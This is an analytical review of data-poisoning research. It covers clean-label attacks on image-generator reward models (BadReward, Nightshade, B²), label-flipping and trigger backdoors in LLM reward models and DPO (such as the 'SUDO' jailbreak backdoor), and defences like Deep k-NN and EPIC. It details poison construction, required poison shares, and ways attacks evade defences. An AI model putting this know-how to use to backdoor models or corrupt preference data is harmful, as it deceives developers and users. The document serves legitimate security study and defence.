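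The "clean" generators seem not to have had preference training. Duan and colleagues attribute a small change in the poisoned generators' general output to training on the clean preference data, which makes sense only if the clean generators did not receive that training. Some of the rise in the table could therefore come from the clean pairs. This matters little for black skin, where the figure rose from 1.56% to 87.50%, but a generator trained on the clean pairs alone would have been a better baseline.

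### Why the cats stayed realistic

GRPO can only strengthen what the generator already draws. If none of the four images shows the concept, the planted preference has no effect. Before training, SD 3.5 drew no anime-style cats in 256 images, and after GRPO it drew five. SDXL's rate rose from 3.91% to 53.13%. In Duan and colleagues' examples, SD 3.5 drew realistic cats even when the prompt asked for flat anime drawings.

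The starting rate does not have to be high, though. SD 3.5 showed a woman with black skin in 1.56% of its images for the trigger "attractive". At that rate, only about 6% of groups of four would contain such an image, yet GRPO raised the rate to 67.58%. Finding no anime cat in 256 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, not much lower than 1.56%. The reward model's preference for anime cats was also the weakest of the six, which may have contributed to the failure.

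The attack's success also depends on how much the developer's training method explores. SD 3.5 normally produces the same image from the same starting noise. Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at every step to make the images in a group differ more, and found that adding too little slowed learning. More exploration would give an uncommon concept more chances to appear, but honest developers also need exploration for the method to work.

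DPO does not require the generator to draw the concept beforehand, but it reached only 15.62% on the same goal. Duan and colleagues suggest that SD 3.5 has too little capacity for flat anime drawings. But SD 3.5 can evidently learn the style, because in their own comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned images brought it to 52.34% with one attack and 63.28% with another.

The DPO loss may be part of the reason. It compares two images, so it can fall when the rejected image becomes less likely, even if the preferred one hardly becomes more likely. The collision may also have been poor, since a drawing style affects the whole image rather than one part.

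### Comparison with poisoned fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a generator on captioned pictures before preference training. Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with Nightshade and B², two attacks on this earlier stage.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a feature-collision attack that can make an image generator draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The attack is meant mainly to help artists and other owners deter developers from taking their images without permission. Each poison is a real picture of a dog with an accurate caption, but the picture is altered so that the generator's image encoder gives it nearly the same features as a cat picture. About 100 poisons were enough to corrupt a concept in SDXL during further training on 100,000 clean images. A cruder attack, which simply paired cat pictures with dog captions, needed 750 poisons for a success rate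 of 85%.

A small number of poisons can work because most concepts are rare in the training data. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker only has to outweigh the influence of the clean images related to the chosen concept. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded on average once the poisons amounted to 2% of those images.

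In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) describe B², an attack that uses images that openly show the concept, with nothing hidden in the pixels, and captions that leave it out. A picture of a bald president in a red tie might carry a caption about a president writing a letter. The caption is true, so comparing images with captions does not expose the attack. The attack used 400 poisoned images, which cost $12 to $18 to make, and a pair of trigger words such as "president" and "writing". With varied prompts containing both words, SDXL drew the bald president with a red tie 64.6% of the time, up from 12.0% before the attack.

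The planted behavior sometimes also appeared when a prompt contained only one of the two trigger words. Naseh and colleagues made SDXL draw female professors in response to prompts containing both "professor" and "cinematic". When the prompt contained only one of these words, the rate of such images still rose from about 15% to 49%.

Duan and colleagues say that BadReward beat the stronger of these two attacks in seven of 12 settings and tied in one. Each setting pairs a goal with a generator, and they count whichever of DPO and GRPO did better. But an attacker who poisons the data doesn't choose the developer's training method. If each method is counted separately, BadReward won eight of 24 comparisons and tied one. Five of the wins and the tie were with DPO, and the other three wins were with GRPO. One of the DPO wins, on strawberries, was by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily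 be chance.

Over the 12 settings, B² averaged 77%, BadReward with DPO 73%, Nightshade 70% and BadReward with GRPO 67%. Without the anime-cat setting on SD 3.5, B² and BadReward with DPO both average about 78%. BadReward is therefore roughly as effective as poisoned fine-tuning, but the figures do not show that it is generally stronger.

The poisoning took effect more slowly with GRPO than with fine-tuning. After the first 128 of 768 poisoned samples, the fine-tuned generator produced the target concept more often than the clean generator for every goal, while with GRPO the rate rose gradually. Duan and colleagues explain that fine-tuning shows the generator the target concept directly, while GRPO has to accumulate a small reward advantage over many updates. This explanation fits B² better than Nightshade, whose images match the concept only in the encoder's representation.

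### Whether the collision does the work

With GRPO, the attacker needs a collision in the reward model's encoder. DPO has no such encoder, so Duan and colleagues describe aiming the collision at the generator's own image encoder, as Nightshade does.

SDXL and SD 3.5 use an encoder to compress each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the generator learns to produce these grids rather than pixels. A decoder then turns a generated grid into a picture. If an altered photograph of a man with hair has the grid of a bald man, the generator in effect trains on the bald man, even if the annotator saw a man with hair.

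A close collision should be harder to achieve in the generator's encoder than in CLIP, because the encoder must keep enough detail for the decoder to redraw the image. SDXL encodes a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image as a grid of 65,536 numbers, and SD 3.5 uses 262,144. The attacker can therefore adjust 48 pixel values per number in SDXL and 12 in SD 3.5, compared with about 196 in CLIP. A perfect collision would also be easy to expose, because decoding the grid would show the target.

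Nightshade's success suggests that the collision doesn't have to be perfect. But Nightshade limited its image changes to a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.07, while BadReward's altered images average 0.22 to 0.23. Because the two attacks constrain the images differently, Nightshade's results can't replace a test of BadReward's collisions in the generator's encoder.

There is fairly good evidence that the collision matters for reward models. Duan and colleagues varied how much each pixel could change. As the limit rose to 8/255, the altered images came much closer to the target's features, and the planted preference reached its maximum. The visible content was meant to stay the same throughout, so the change in features is the most natural explanation for the stronger preference. At that limit, the altered images shifted the average reward even more than openly shown targets did. This is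 surprising for an imitation, and feature distance alone does not explain it.

The main paper has no comparable test for DPO. It reports the distance between altered images and targets only in the reward model's encoder, and includes no DPO run with the same pairs but unaltered images. The supplement compares collisions with random pixel changes, but only for reward models. It is also not entirely clear whether DPO received its own poisons, because the description of the generator experiments can be read as saying that the same pairs were used for both methods. Pairs made to collide in CLIP might well not collide in the generator's encoder.

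The collision is still the most likely cause of the DPO results. Neither image in a poisoned pair visibly shows the concept, so an uncorrupted comparison would be unlikely to teach the generator to draw bald CEOs or bloody accidents. The preferred images could share other traits, since they come from only two generators, but it's hard to see how those traits would produce all six concepts. Training on the unaltered pairs would show how much of the effect remains without the collision.

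### Quality on ordinary prompts

A developer who tested the poisoned generators on ordinary prompts would notice little. Duan and colleagues tested them on 1,920 random prompts from the clean dataset. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and PickScore, a reward model that predicts human preferences, both changed by at most 0.6%. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of images with a reference set, improved by 4.5% for SDXL and 2.1% for SD 3.5. FID probably improved because training made the generators' output more like that of Flux, which produced the reference images and many of the images in the clean preference data.

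These scores would not detect a concept that also appears in images generated without the trigger, as long as the images still looked good. For example, a poisoned generator might draw more bald managers as well as more bald CEOs. The main paper does not report how often the concepts appeared without their triggers.

On prompts with a trigger, the distance from the reference images grew by 20.9% for SDXL and 18.2% for SD 3.5, as expected if the content changed. CLIPScore fell by 5.5% for SDXL and 3.0% for SD 3.5, and PickScore fell by 6.3% and 5.3%, respectively. Duan and colleagues call the declines moderate and conclude that image quality did not suffer.

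The PickScore results do not support this well, because PickScore varies little between good and bad generators and SDXL's score fell by 1.44 points. For comparison, SD 3.5 gained 1.59 points when Liu and colleagues trained it specifically to raise PickScore, with the drift penalty. It lost 1.18 points when they trained it on object placement without the penalty, which visibly damaged its images. The prompts differ between the two papers, and PickScore may simply give lower scores to blood or unrequested styles. Even so, a developer who tracked the score separately for prompts containing particular common words might notice something wrong.

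### Filtering the output

Developers can also put a filter between the generator and the user. Duan and colleagues tested two unsafe-image filters, the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker and Q16, on 256 images for each goal.

Before filtering, 159 of the 256 accident images (62.11%) contained blood. Q16 blocked 149 of these, so the share of generated images that contained blood and got through fell to 3.91%. It also blocked 43 of the 97 images without blood, so users would have received only 64 images, a quarter of the total, and ten of those contained blood. The Safety Checker blocked only eight of the images with blood, which left the share at 58.98%.

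For the other five goals, neither filter lowered the concept appearance rate by more than 2.73 percentage points, or seven images in 256. There is no reason to block a picture of a strawberry, a bald man or someone wearing glasses. The harm comes from how often the generator produces such pictures, which a filter that checks one image at a time cannot measure. A developer could instead generate many images from the same prompt before and after training and compare what appears in them. The prompt would have to contain the right trigger, and Naseh and colleagues point out that pairs of trigger words are much harder to find.

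## Whether collisions work on reward models for text

A single query of a preprint archive on 4 December 2026 found no published clean-label collision attack on a reward model that scores text, though one may exist. Researchers have attacked text classifiers with correctly labelled examples and something close to a collision. They have also poisoned text reward models, but mostly by changing the labels.

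BadReward would be harder to repeat on text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and because developers often train the whole text reward model instead of freezing its encoder.

### Words have no small changes

BadReward's search adjusts the brightness of each pixel slightly, in the direction given by the gradient. Words can't be adjusted slightly, and replacing even one makes a change that readers can see. The gradient also helps less with text. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, but a small step away from the numbers for "film" usually leads to a point that belongs to no word.

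Attackers therefore look for changes that readers would accept even if they noticed them. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), many clean-label attacks on text replace words with synonyms for this reason. The review proposes measuring how often people disagree with a poison's label, but few attackers collect the human labels this requires.

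Short texts also give the attacker little to adjust. If a film review has 19 words and the attacker can choose among 60 candidates for each, there are about 6 × 10³³ possible versions. That is too many to try, but equivalent to only about 112 yes-or-no choices. The smaller version of BERT, a pretrained language model, turns a sentence into 768 features, so 112 choices are too few to set even the sign of each feature independently. An image, by contrast, offers many pixel values per feature. Close collisions should therefore be rare for short texts. However, a head may respond to only a few directions in feature space, which would leave the attacker less to match.

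The attack may be easier with preference data. A 200-word answer offers about ten times as many choices as the review. An attacker who supplies both answers also doesn't need to stay close to a particular base, because any answer that honest annotators prefer would work.

### Encoders that the developer trains

Developers typically fine-tune a language model before they turn it into a reward model. For example, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on conversations before adding the linear head. If training on preferences also changes the encoder, it can separate a poison from its target, as training the encoder did with the frogs and airplanes.

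Freezing the encoder at that point would not remove the attacker's difficulty, because the developer would already have fine-tuned it and a public copy of LLaMA-2 would only be a substitute. Duan and colleagues could assume that the attacker has an exact copy because CLIP-RM uses a public encoder without modifying it.

### Rewriting sentences to approach a target

Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, came closest to a collision on text with honest labels. They attacked classifiers, and each attack targeted a single sentence, such as a negative film review that the attacker wants classified as positive. The attacker does not alter the target or add a trigger.

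The attacker first fine-tunes BERT on the clean training data and computes the target's features. The attacker then takes the 300 training sentences with the desired label that lie closest to the target and rewrites them to bring their features closer still. The aim is the same as in *Poison Frogs*, but instead of a pixel penalty, the attack requires that each rewritten sentence stay similar in meaning to the original and that a language model not assign it too low a probability.

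The attacker has to search by trial and error, hiding each word in turn and measuring how much closer the rest of the sentence comes to the target. The words whose removal brings it closest are the most likely to be replaced. The attacker uses BERT to generate 60 words that fit the gap and a separate set of word vectors to filter out antonyms. A genetic algorithm then starts from many versions of the sentence, each with one new word, and repeatedly mixes pairs of them, picking versions closer to the target more often.

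In one film review, the search replaced "freshness" with "sexiness" and changed "Seattle" to "Vancouver" in the title *Sleepless in Seattle*. The distance to the target fell from 284.5 to 17.8, but an ordinary training sentence was already at 19.7. Across the six examples in the paper, the rewritten sentences were between 2% and 36% closer to their targets than the nearest ordinary sentence. They were near neighbours of their targets, which is a looser match than the image attacks were meant to produce.

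Gan and colleagues then froze BERT and trained the classifier on the clean and rewritten sentences together. They tried the attack 300 times and obtained these results with the smaller BERT:

| Task | Attack success | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Approximate share of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 98.0% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 0.7% |
| Offensive or inoffensive post | 99.0% | 84.1% | 83.1% | 0.4% |
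| Topic of a news item | 92.8% | 93.6% | 92.5% | 0.3% |

With the larger BERT, success ranged from 96.7% to 100%. For reviews and posts, a few dozen poisons were enough for over 90%.

These rates probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each task to get a high success rate while limiting the loss of accuracy, but a real attacker does not choose the developer's learning rate. Accuracy still fell by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a single poison in *Poison Frogs*. The attacker in these experiments also knew the encoder and had the clean training data.

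The planted error usually remained when the researchers reworded the target. Success fell from 98% to 88% when they translated the target into German and back before classifying it, and to 76% when they paraphrased it into a fixed sentence structure. In the image benchmark, mirroring the target defeated most collisions, although that test retrained the whole network. A text encoder gives paraphrases similar features, so an attacker may not need to predict the target's exact wording.

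### Whether the labels were honest

Three annotators checked 300 examples for each attack method and judged 99% to 100% of the labels correct for the rewritten sentences. This result may be weaker than it looks, because the 300 examples may have come from the whole training set, including clean sentences. Gan and colleagues explain the result partly by the small number of poisons, which would matter only if the examples were drawn that way. The sample of film reviews would then have contained about two poisons.

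In a second test, annotators saw 40 poisons among 160 clean sentences and had to say which ones a machine had written. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed poisons and false alarms, were between 51 and 68 out of 100, while guessing would give about 45. The scores were 81 to 87 for an older attack that inserts rare words. The rewritten sentences were thus fairly hard to spot, but annotators were not asked whether the labels were right.

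Labels such as "positive" or "world news" can also stay correct after a lot of rewriting. In one news item, the search changed "developing nations" to "developed nations", and the item was still world news. But an annotator comparing two answers to a question might well reject the one with the wrong fact, so synonym swaps that keep a topic label correct could reverse a preference.

Other researchers have planted triggers in correctly labelled text without using collisions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 correctly labelled examples raised the misclassification rate to 55.6%. The rate reached only 24.8% in a model with 770 million parameters. Instruction tuning changes the language model itself, so the result shows that correctly labelled examples can do harm without a frozen encoder. But the attack links a phrase to a label and does not make one text's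 features match another's.

### Flipping the preferences closest to a target

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked reward models using only false labels. The attacker can reverse annotators' choices but cannot write or alter any text. The results are still relevant to collisions because the attacker can use feature distances to decide which choices to reverse.

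Suppose the attacker wants to promote one particular answer. The attacker computes the distance

‖φ(rejected answer) − φ(target answer)‖

for every preference pair and flips the pairs with the smallest distances. Training then raises the scores of answers close to the target, and the target's score rises with them. To demote an answer, the attacker flips the pairs whose preferred answers lie closest to it. Collision attackers create neighbours for the target, whereas this attacker uses neighbours that the dataset already contains.

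Wu and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, using about 30,000 pairs of answers labelled by which was less harmful. They tried to promote the answer that the clean model scored lowest, which should be the hardest case. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate. They did only one run because of the computation required.

They attribute this result to the data, which contain a limited set of prompts and many identical answers. The attacker could therefore flip pairs whose rejected answers were practically copies of the target. This also explains why fine-tuning the language model did not prevent the attack, since training can separate a collided image from its target but cannot separate two copies of the same text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a collision between different texts would survive fine-tuning.

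On these data, ranking the pairs by how close their clean reward scores were to the target's worked about as well as ranking them by embedding distance. Ranking by feature distance clearly did better in a test on Amazon product reviews, where BERT's features served as fixed inputs. The best attack in that test succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and every time with 5% flipped.

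The attack on a linear reward model with the same features did not succeed every time until 10% of labels were flipped. The linear model classified only 92.3% of its training comparisons correctly, while the larger network fitted all of them. A model that cannot fit every comparison may fail to fit some of the false ones.

Poisoning the reward model also changed the language model trained with it. Wu and colleagues chose a random target answer that the language model normally gave less than 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, it gave that answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

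They recommend having many people judge each pair and taking the majority vote. In the full version of the safety dataset, only 70 annotators labelled about 330,000 pairs, so four malicious ones could have poisoned nearly 6%. Majority voting would help against false labels, but in a clean-label attack the extra honest annotators would mostly confirm the label the attacker wants.

### Why fewer features make flips cheaper

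An attacker can often produce the same poisoned reward model with fewer flipped preference labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) shows that the possible reduction depends on how many features the model has relative to the number of preference pairs.

Suppose the encoder is frozen and the reward is w·φ(x). For pair i, let d_i be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and let θ_i be the share of annotators who prefer the first. Training has reached its optimum when

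Σ σ(w·d_i) d_i = Σ θ_i d_i.

The labels appear only on the right-hand side, which has one number per feature. If two sets of labels give the same right-hand side, they also give the same reward model.

In an invented example with five pairs and one feature, the first answer's feature value exceeds the second's by 4 in one pair and by 1 in each of the other four. Annotators always prefer the first answer, so the right-hand side is 8. Flipping the label of the large pair lowers it to 4, as does flipping the labels of all four small pairs. Either change makes the trained weight zero, so the attacker can remove the feature's influence with one flip instead of four.

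Now suppose a second feature differs by 1 in the large pair and not at all in the others. Flipping the four small pairs gives a right-hand side of (4, 1), while flipping the large pair gives (4, 0), so the two attacks no longer produce the same model. Each additional feature adds a condition that a smaller set of flips must meet to produce the same model. With many more pairs than features, the attacker still has many sets to choose from. If there are as many independent features as pairs, only the original set works.

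This differs from *Poison Frogs*, where having more features than training images helped the attacker, because the two attackers have different goals. The *Poison Frogs* attacker wants to change how one target is classified, and benefits when the head can fit a single poison image without affecting anything else. Kusaka and colleagues' attacker wants to reproduce an entire reward function with fewer label flips.

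The method was tested by training whole language models with DPO. It started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. It needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on 160,800 pairs, and 8% to 13% fewer on 73,907 pairs. On the smallest dataset, where the models had more features than there were training pairs, it did not reduce the number of flips.

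The attacks with fewer flips were sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the answers of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, became 27% longer instead of 55%. The researchers had calculated the flips from the features at the start of training, as if the encoder would stay fixed. Those features remained useful even though training changed them, which is mildly encouraging for a collision attacker. But these pairs contained ordinary answers, and training was less likely to separate them than to separate a poison from its target.

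Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, also studied flipped labels and reached a related result for a simplified form of DPO with fixed features. Each flip shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector, a multiple of the difference between the two answers' features. To make training end at the weights the attacker wants, the shifts must add up to a particular vector. If that vector has length G, no set of K flips can reach it exactly when

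G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

B is the length of the largest shift, and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If B is 1, the shifts from ten flips can add up to a length of at most 10 when μ is 1, but only about 5.3 when μ is 0.2. So attacks are easier on data with many similar pairs, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their 0.3% figure.

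The tests were small. In one, Yang and colleagues planted a seven-flip solution among 50 real preference pairs, and both of their search methods found it. For models with trained encoders, the shift a flip causes generally changes as the weights change, so flips that add up correctly at the start may not do so later.

### How much poison the attacks needed

The amount of poison used in label-changing attacks is a rough guide to how much a clean-label attack on text would need, though the clean-label attack would probably need more. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that clean-label backdoors typically need a much higher share of poison than label flipping. This is probably because the rest of a correctly labelled text already predicts its label, so learning the trigger does less to reduce the training loss. A collision might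 reduce this disadvantage by also changing what the encoder passes to the head.

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an annotator ends harmful prompts with a secret word such as "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as better. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 75% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. With 4%, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not fall even with 10% of the data poisoned. Poisoning the most harmful conversations worked hardly better than poisoning randomly chosen ones.

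The chat model was harder to corrupt than the reward model, and reliably responded to the trigger only when about 5% of the labels were false. The attacker can choose which of two answers is labeled as better during reward training, but during reinforcement learning the chat model generates its own answers. A smaller share of false labels was enough when training lasted longer or when the attacker poisoned only one topic, such as murder.

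In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models, using DPO for their main experiments. One of their attacks swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the data. Another poisons 3% of the data without swapping the answers. It uses a language model to add a name such as "Tesla" to the preferred answer, and appends a trigger sentence to the prompt. Averaged over four names or topics, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 81.9 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by only 0.67 in Yi-1.5-9b. Within a single model, Llama-2-7b, the rise was 95.9 points for "Trump" but 4.3 for "Tesla".

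Honest annotators might well agree with many of the labels in this second attack, since a good answer with one added name may still be better than a bad one. The main experiments did not test this. The attack is not a collision either, because the name is visible in the text. The answers with the added name resemble the undisguised targets in the BadReward annotator study.

More recent work suggests that poisoned preferences alone may not be enough to corrupt a chat model through reinforcement learning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen3 with flipped labels and a trigger. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on the final model. When the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in earlier fine-tuning, the attack worked on the larger models but not on the smallest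 Qwen3.

This seems inconsistent with Rando and Tramèr's figure of 5%. They too included poisoned data in the earlier fine-tuning, which may explain part of their success, but they say the attack also works when that data is clean. The models and training settings differ, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

DPO was easier to poison. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs made it comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and flipping 2% raised this to 100%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs also led to 100% compliance.

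BadReward changed image generators through reinforcement learning, so such training is not always as much of a barrier. But those generators already drew most of the attacker's concepts occasionally, whereas a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests seldom produces the answers a jailbreak attacker wants. If that explains the difference, a collision attack on text would be more likely to succeed if it targeted something the model already does occasionally, such as mentioning a brand.

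## Finding collisions in a labelled training set

A collided image can look like an ordinary frog and be labelled "frog", yet lie among airplanes in feature space. The image and its features each look normal alone, so a defender has to check whether the label matches those of the image's neighbours in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used this mismatch to find 799 of 800 collision poisons. The same method found far fewer in later tests, where attackers had to keep their changes smaller. SAGE, Han and colleagues' defence, found nearly all the poisons on one dataset and half on another, but the defender must already have identified a few.

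### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

Deep k-NN computes the features of every training image and, for each image, finds the k others with the closest features. The defender keeps an image if its label is the most common among these neighbours, and otherwise drops it before training. They don't need to know the target or have a set of trusted images. The method needs an encoder that separates the classes and labels that are mostly right, and a clean-label attack doesn't change the labels.

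Suppose five poisons labelled "frog" lie close together among airplanes. With k = 5, a poison's nearest neighbours may be the four other poisons and one airplane, so "frog" wins the vote four to one and the poison is kept. With k = 10, the neighbours are the four other poisons and six airplanes, so "airplane" wins six to four and the poison is removed.

If there are n poisons, each has at most n − 1 others among its neighbours. When all remaining neighbours belong to the target's class, they outvote the poisons once

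k − (n − 1) > n − 1, which means k > 2(n − 1).

For five poisons, k = 9 is enough. Neighbours from several classes could split the vote and let the poisons win without a majority, but Peri and colleagues usually found only two classes in a neighbourhood.

They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. The first was the attack from *Poison Frogs* on a small AlexNet whose layers were all retrained, with 16 sets of 50 poisons and k = 5,000. The second was the convex polytope attack on eight pretrained networks, with 102 sets of five poisons among 500 training images and k = 50. They counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence.

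The Deep k-NN paper compares its method with three other ways to remove images. A distance-to-centre check drops the images in each class that lie farthest from the class's average features. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of a class and drops the images outside it. Random removal serves as a control.

| Defence | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
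|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance to centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Deep k-NN removes only a small share of the clean images, but there are so many of them that they make up most of what it drops. In the first test, it dropped about 300 clean images (0.6% of 50,000) and there were only 50 poisons, so about six of every seven dropped images were harmless. In the second test, about four of every five were. Removing them hardly affects the trained model, whose accuracy was 74.6% in the first test and 93.9% in the second. The false positives matter more to a defender who wants to know which images an attacker altered.

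Peri and colleagues were surprised that the distance-to-centre check did so much better against polytope poisons. In both tests, it removed about as many images from the poisoned class as there were poisons, so it would have caught them all if they had been farther from the centre than every real image of the class. In the first test, half of the removed images were real frogs. The small AlexNet in that test misclassifies a quarter of new images, so it probably spreads each class more widely than the networks in the second test do.

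### Choosing k and protecting rare classes

A defender does not know how many poisons to expect, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their polytope test, with 50 images per class, the defence began to work fully at k = 10 and stopped every attack on all eight networks at k = 50 and above.

A very large k harms clean images. Suppose each class has 50 images and k is 99. A clean frog image has only 49 other frog images to vote for it. If the next-closest class is "airplane", the neighbourhood may contain all 50 airplane images, and the frog image loses by one vote even though it lies in the middle of its class. This fits the measurements, in which accuracy began to fall when k exceeded twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times.

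Rare classes are harder to protect. Suppose the target's class has only 20 images and k is 100. Even if all 20 are neighbours of a poison, the other 80 neighbours belong to other classes, and up to 49 of them may share the poison's label. In a test with k = 100, the defence became less reliable once the target's class was less than 70% of the size of the other classes.

The remedy is to copy images from rare classes until all classes are the same size. If the defender copies the 20 images to make 50, the poison has 50 neighbours from the target's class, enough to outvote those from its own class. With this change, Peri and colleagues stopped nearly every attack at all the class sizes they tried. Test accuracy also rose by 8% when the class was very small.

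### Bullseye Polytope against the same defence

Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against both polytope attacks, using frozen encoders and 500 training images. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| k | Bullseye Polytope, 5 poisons | Convex polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye Polytope, 10 poisons | Convex polytope, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.5% | 37.25% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
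| 1 | 20.5% | 6.75% | 49.25% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |

At small values of k, the defence removes far fewer poisons made with Bullseye Polytope than with the convex polytope attack. With ten poisons and k = 8, it removed an average of 5.7 Bullseye poisons and 9.0 convex polytope poisons. The defence usually keeps a poison only if at least half of its neighbours share its label, so the Bullseye poisons probably lie closer to one another or to real images of their own class.

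The advantage disappears at about the value of k that the vote count predicts. For five poisons, 2(n − 1) is 8, and the attack stops working between k = 8 and k = 10. For ten poisons, 2(n − 1) is 18, and the success rate is 3% at k = 18 and almost zero at k = 22. Following the advice to use k = 50 would stop both attacks.

Even with a large k, poisons are difficult to detect if they outnumber the images in the target's class. They can then form the majority in their own neighbourhood, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that most go undetected in this case.

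The other difficult case is a target that belongs to none of the classes, such as a stranger that a face-recognition system should reject. No class of correctly labelled images surrounds such a target, so the poisons' neighbours may come from many classes. When the researchers used pictures of flowers as targets for a classifier with no flower class, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at k = 50. Stopping it completely required a k above 150 and meant removing more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of which were clean.

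The distance-to-centre check works poorly when there are more poisons, because they pull the class's average towards themselves. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the training set only lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 75% to 70%.

### Encoders that resist small changes

A developer can also try to prevent collisions instead of removing them. Peri and colleagues used adversarial training, which researchers designed against attacks on a finished model's inputs. For each training image, a search first finds the small pixel change that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered image:

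minimise over the weights: max L(x + δ, y), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

The training uses an ε of 8 brightness levels. A network trained this way has to give nearly the same answer for an image and its altered copies, so small changes should move the image's features less. An attacker with a limited pixel budget then has more trouble bringing a ship's features close to a frog's.

The encoder stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks without removing any images, but accuracy fell from about 94% to 85.2%, a large loss for protecting one unknown image. Peri and colleagues suggest training an encoder this way mainly for developers who already need to defend against attackers who alter inputs after training.

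The test also doesn't show how well the encoder would resist an attacker who has a copy of it. The attackers built their poisons on ordinary networks, and polytope poisons transfer imperfectly even between those. Some of the 98.6% may therefore come from the mismatch between the encoders rather than from resistance to small changes.

### Searching without trusting neighbours' labels

Two older defences look for statistical traces of poisoning within each class. Tran, Li and Madry proposed spectral signatures in 2018 to find backdoor poisons. The method finds the direction in which the features of all images in one class vary most, scores each image by how far its features lie along that direction, and removes the images with the highest scores.

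This method assumes that the poisons' features are shifted in a common direction, and far enough to outweigh the class's ordinary variation. If poisons make up a share p of the class and are shifted by a distance D, the variance in that direction grows by p(1 − p)D². With D = 10, the increase is 9 if p is 10% but only about 1 if p is 1%. If the clean images' largest variance in any direction is 4, the method finds the direction of the shift in the first case but probably picks a different one in the second.

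In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested the method against collisions. They poisoned 10% of the dog images in CIFAR-10 and selected the 100 dog images with the lowest scores, which should be the cleanest. Thirteen of these were poisons, compared with the ten expected from random selection. On each of three small subsets of ImageNet, the method did better than random selection. They took the features from a network trained on the poisoned data, and such training can move a collided image back towards its own class. That may have left little for the method to find on CIFAR-10.

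Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues also proposed in 2018, splits the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. It assumes that the poisons form their own group, which is plausible when they all carry the same visible patch. Peri and colleagues point out that polytope poisons surround the target and need not form a recognisable cluster. A clean class can also split into two natural groups, such as dogs indoors and dogs on grass, and the developer would then lose the smaller one.

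The results of activation clustering vary widely. Han and colleagues tested it against four clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of one from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for isolated examples instead of groups. Their defence, EPIC, compares training examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the network. They argue that an effective poison starts from its own base and moves towards the target's gradient along its own path, so during training its gradient differs from those of its class and from those of the other effective poisons.

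EPIC works in four steps:

1. Train the network normally for a few passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples so that every other example has a gradient close to one of them.
3. Assign each example to the nearest central one, and drop any central example to which no other example belongs.
4. Continue training, and repeat the search every few passes.

The central examples make up 10% to 30% of the data, which is enough for an isolated image to become one. To save time, EPIC compares only gradients with respect to the last layer's input.

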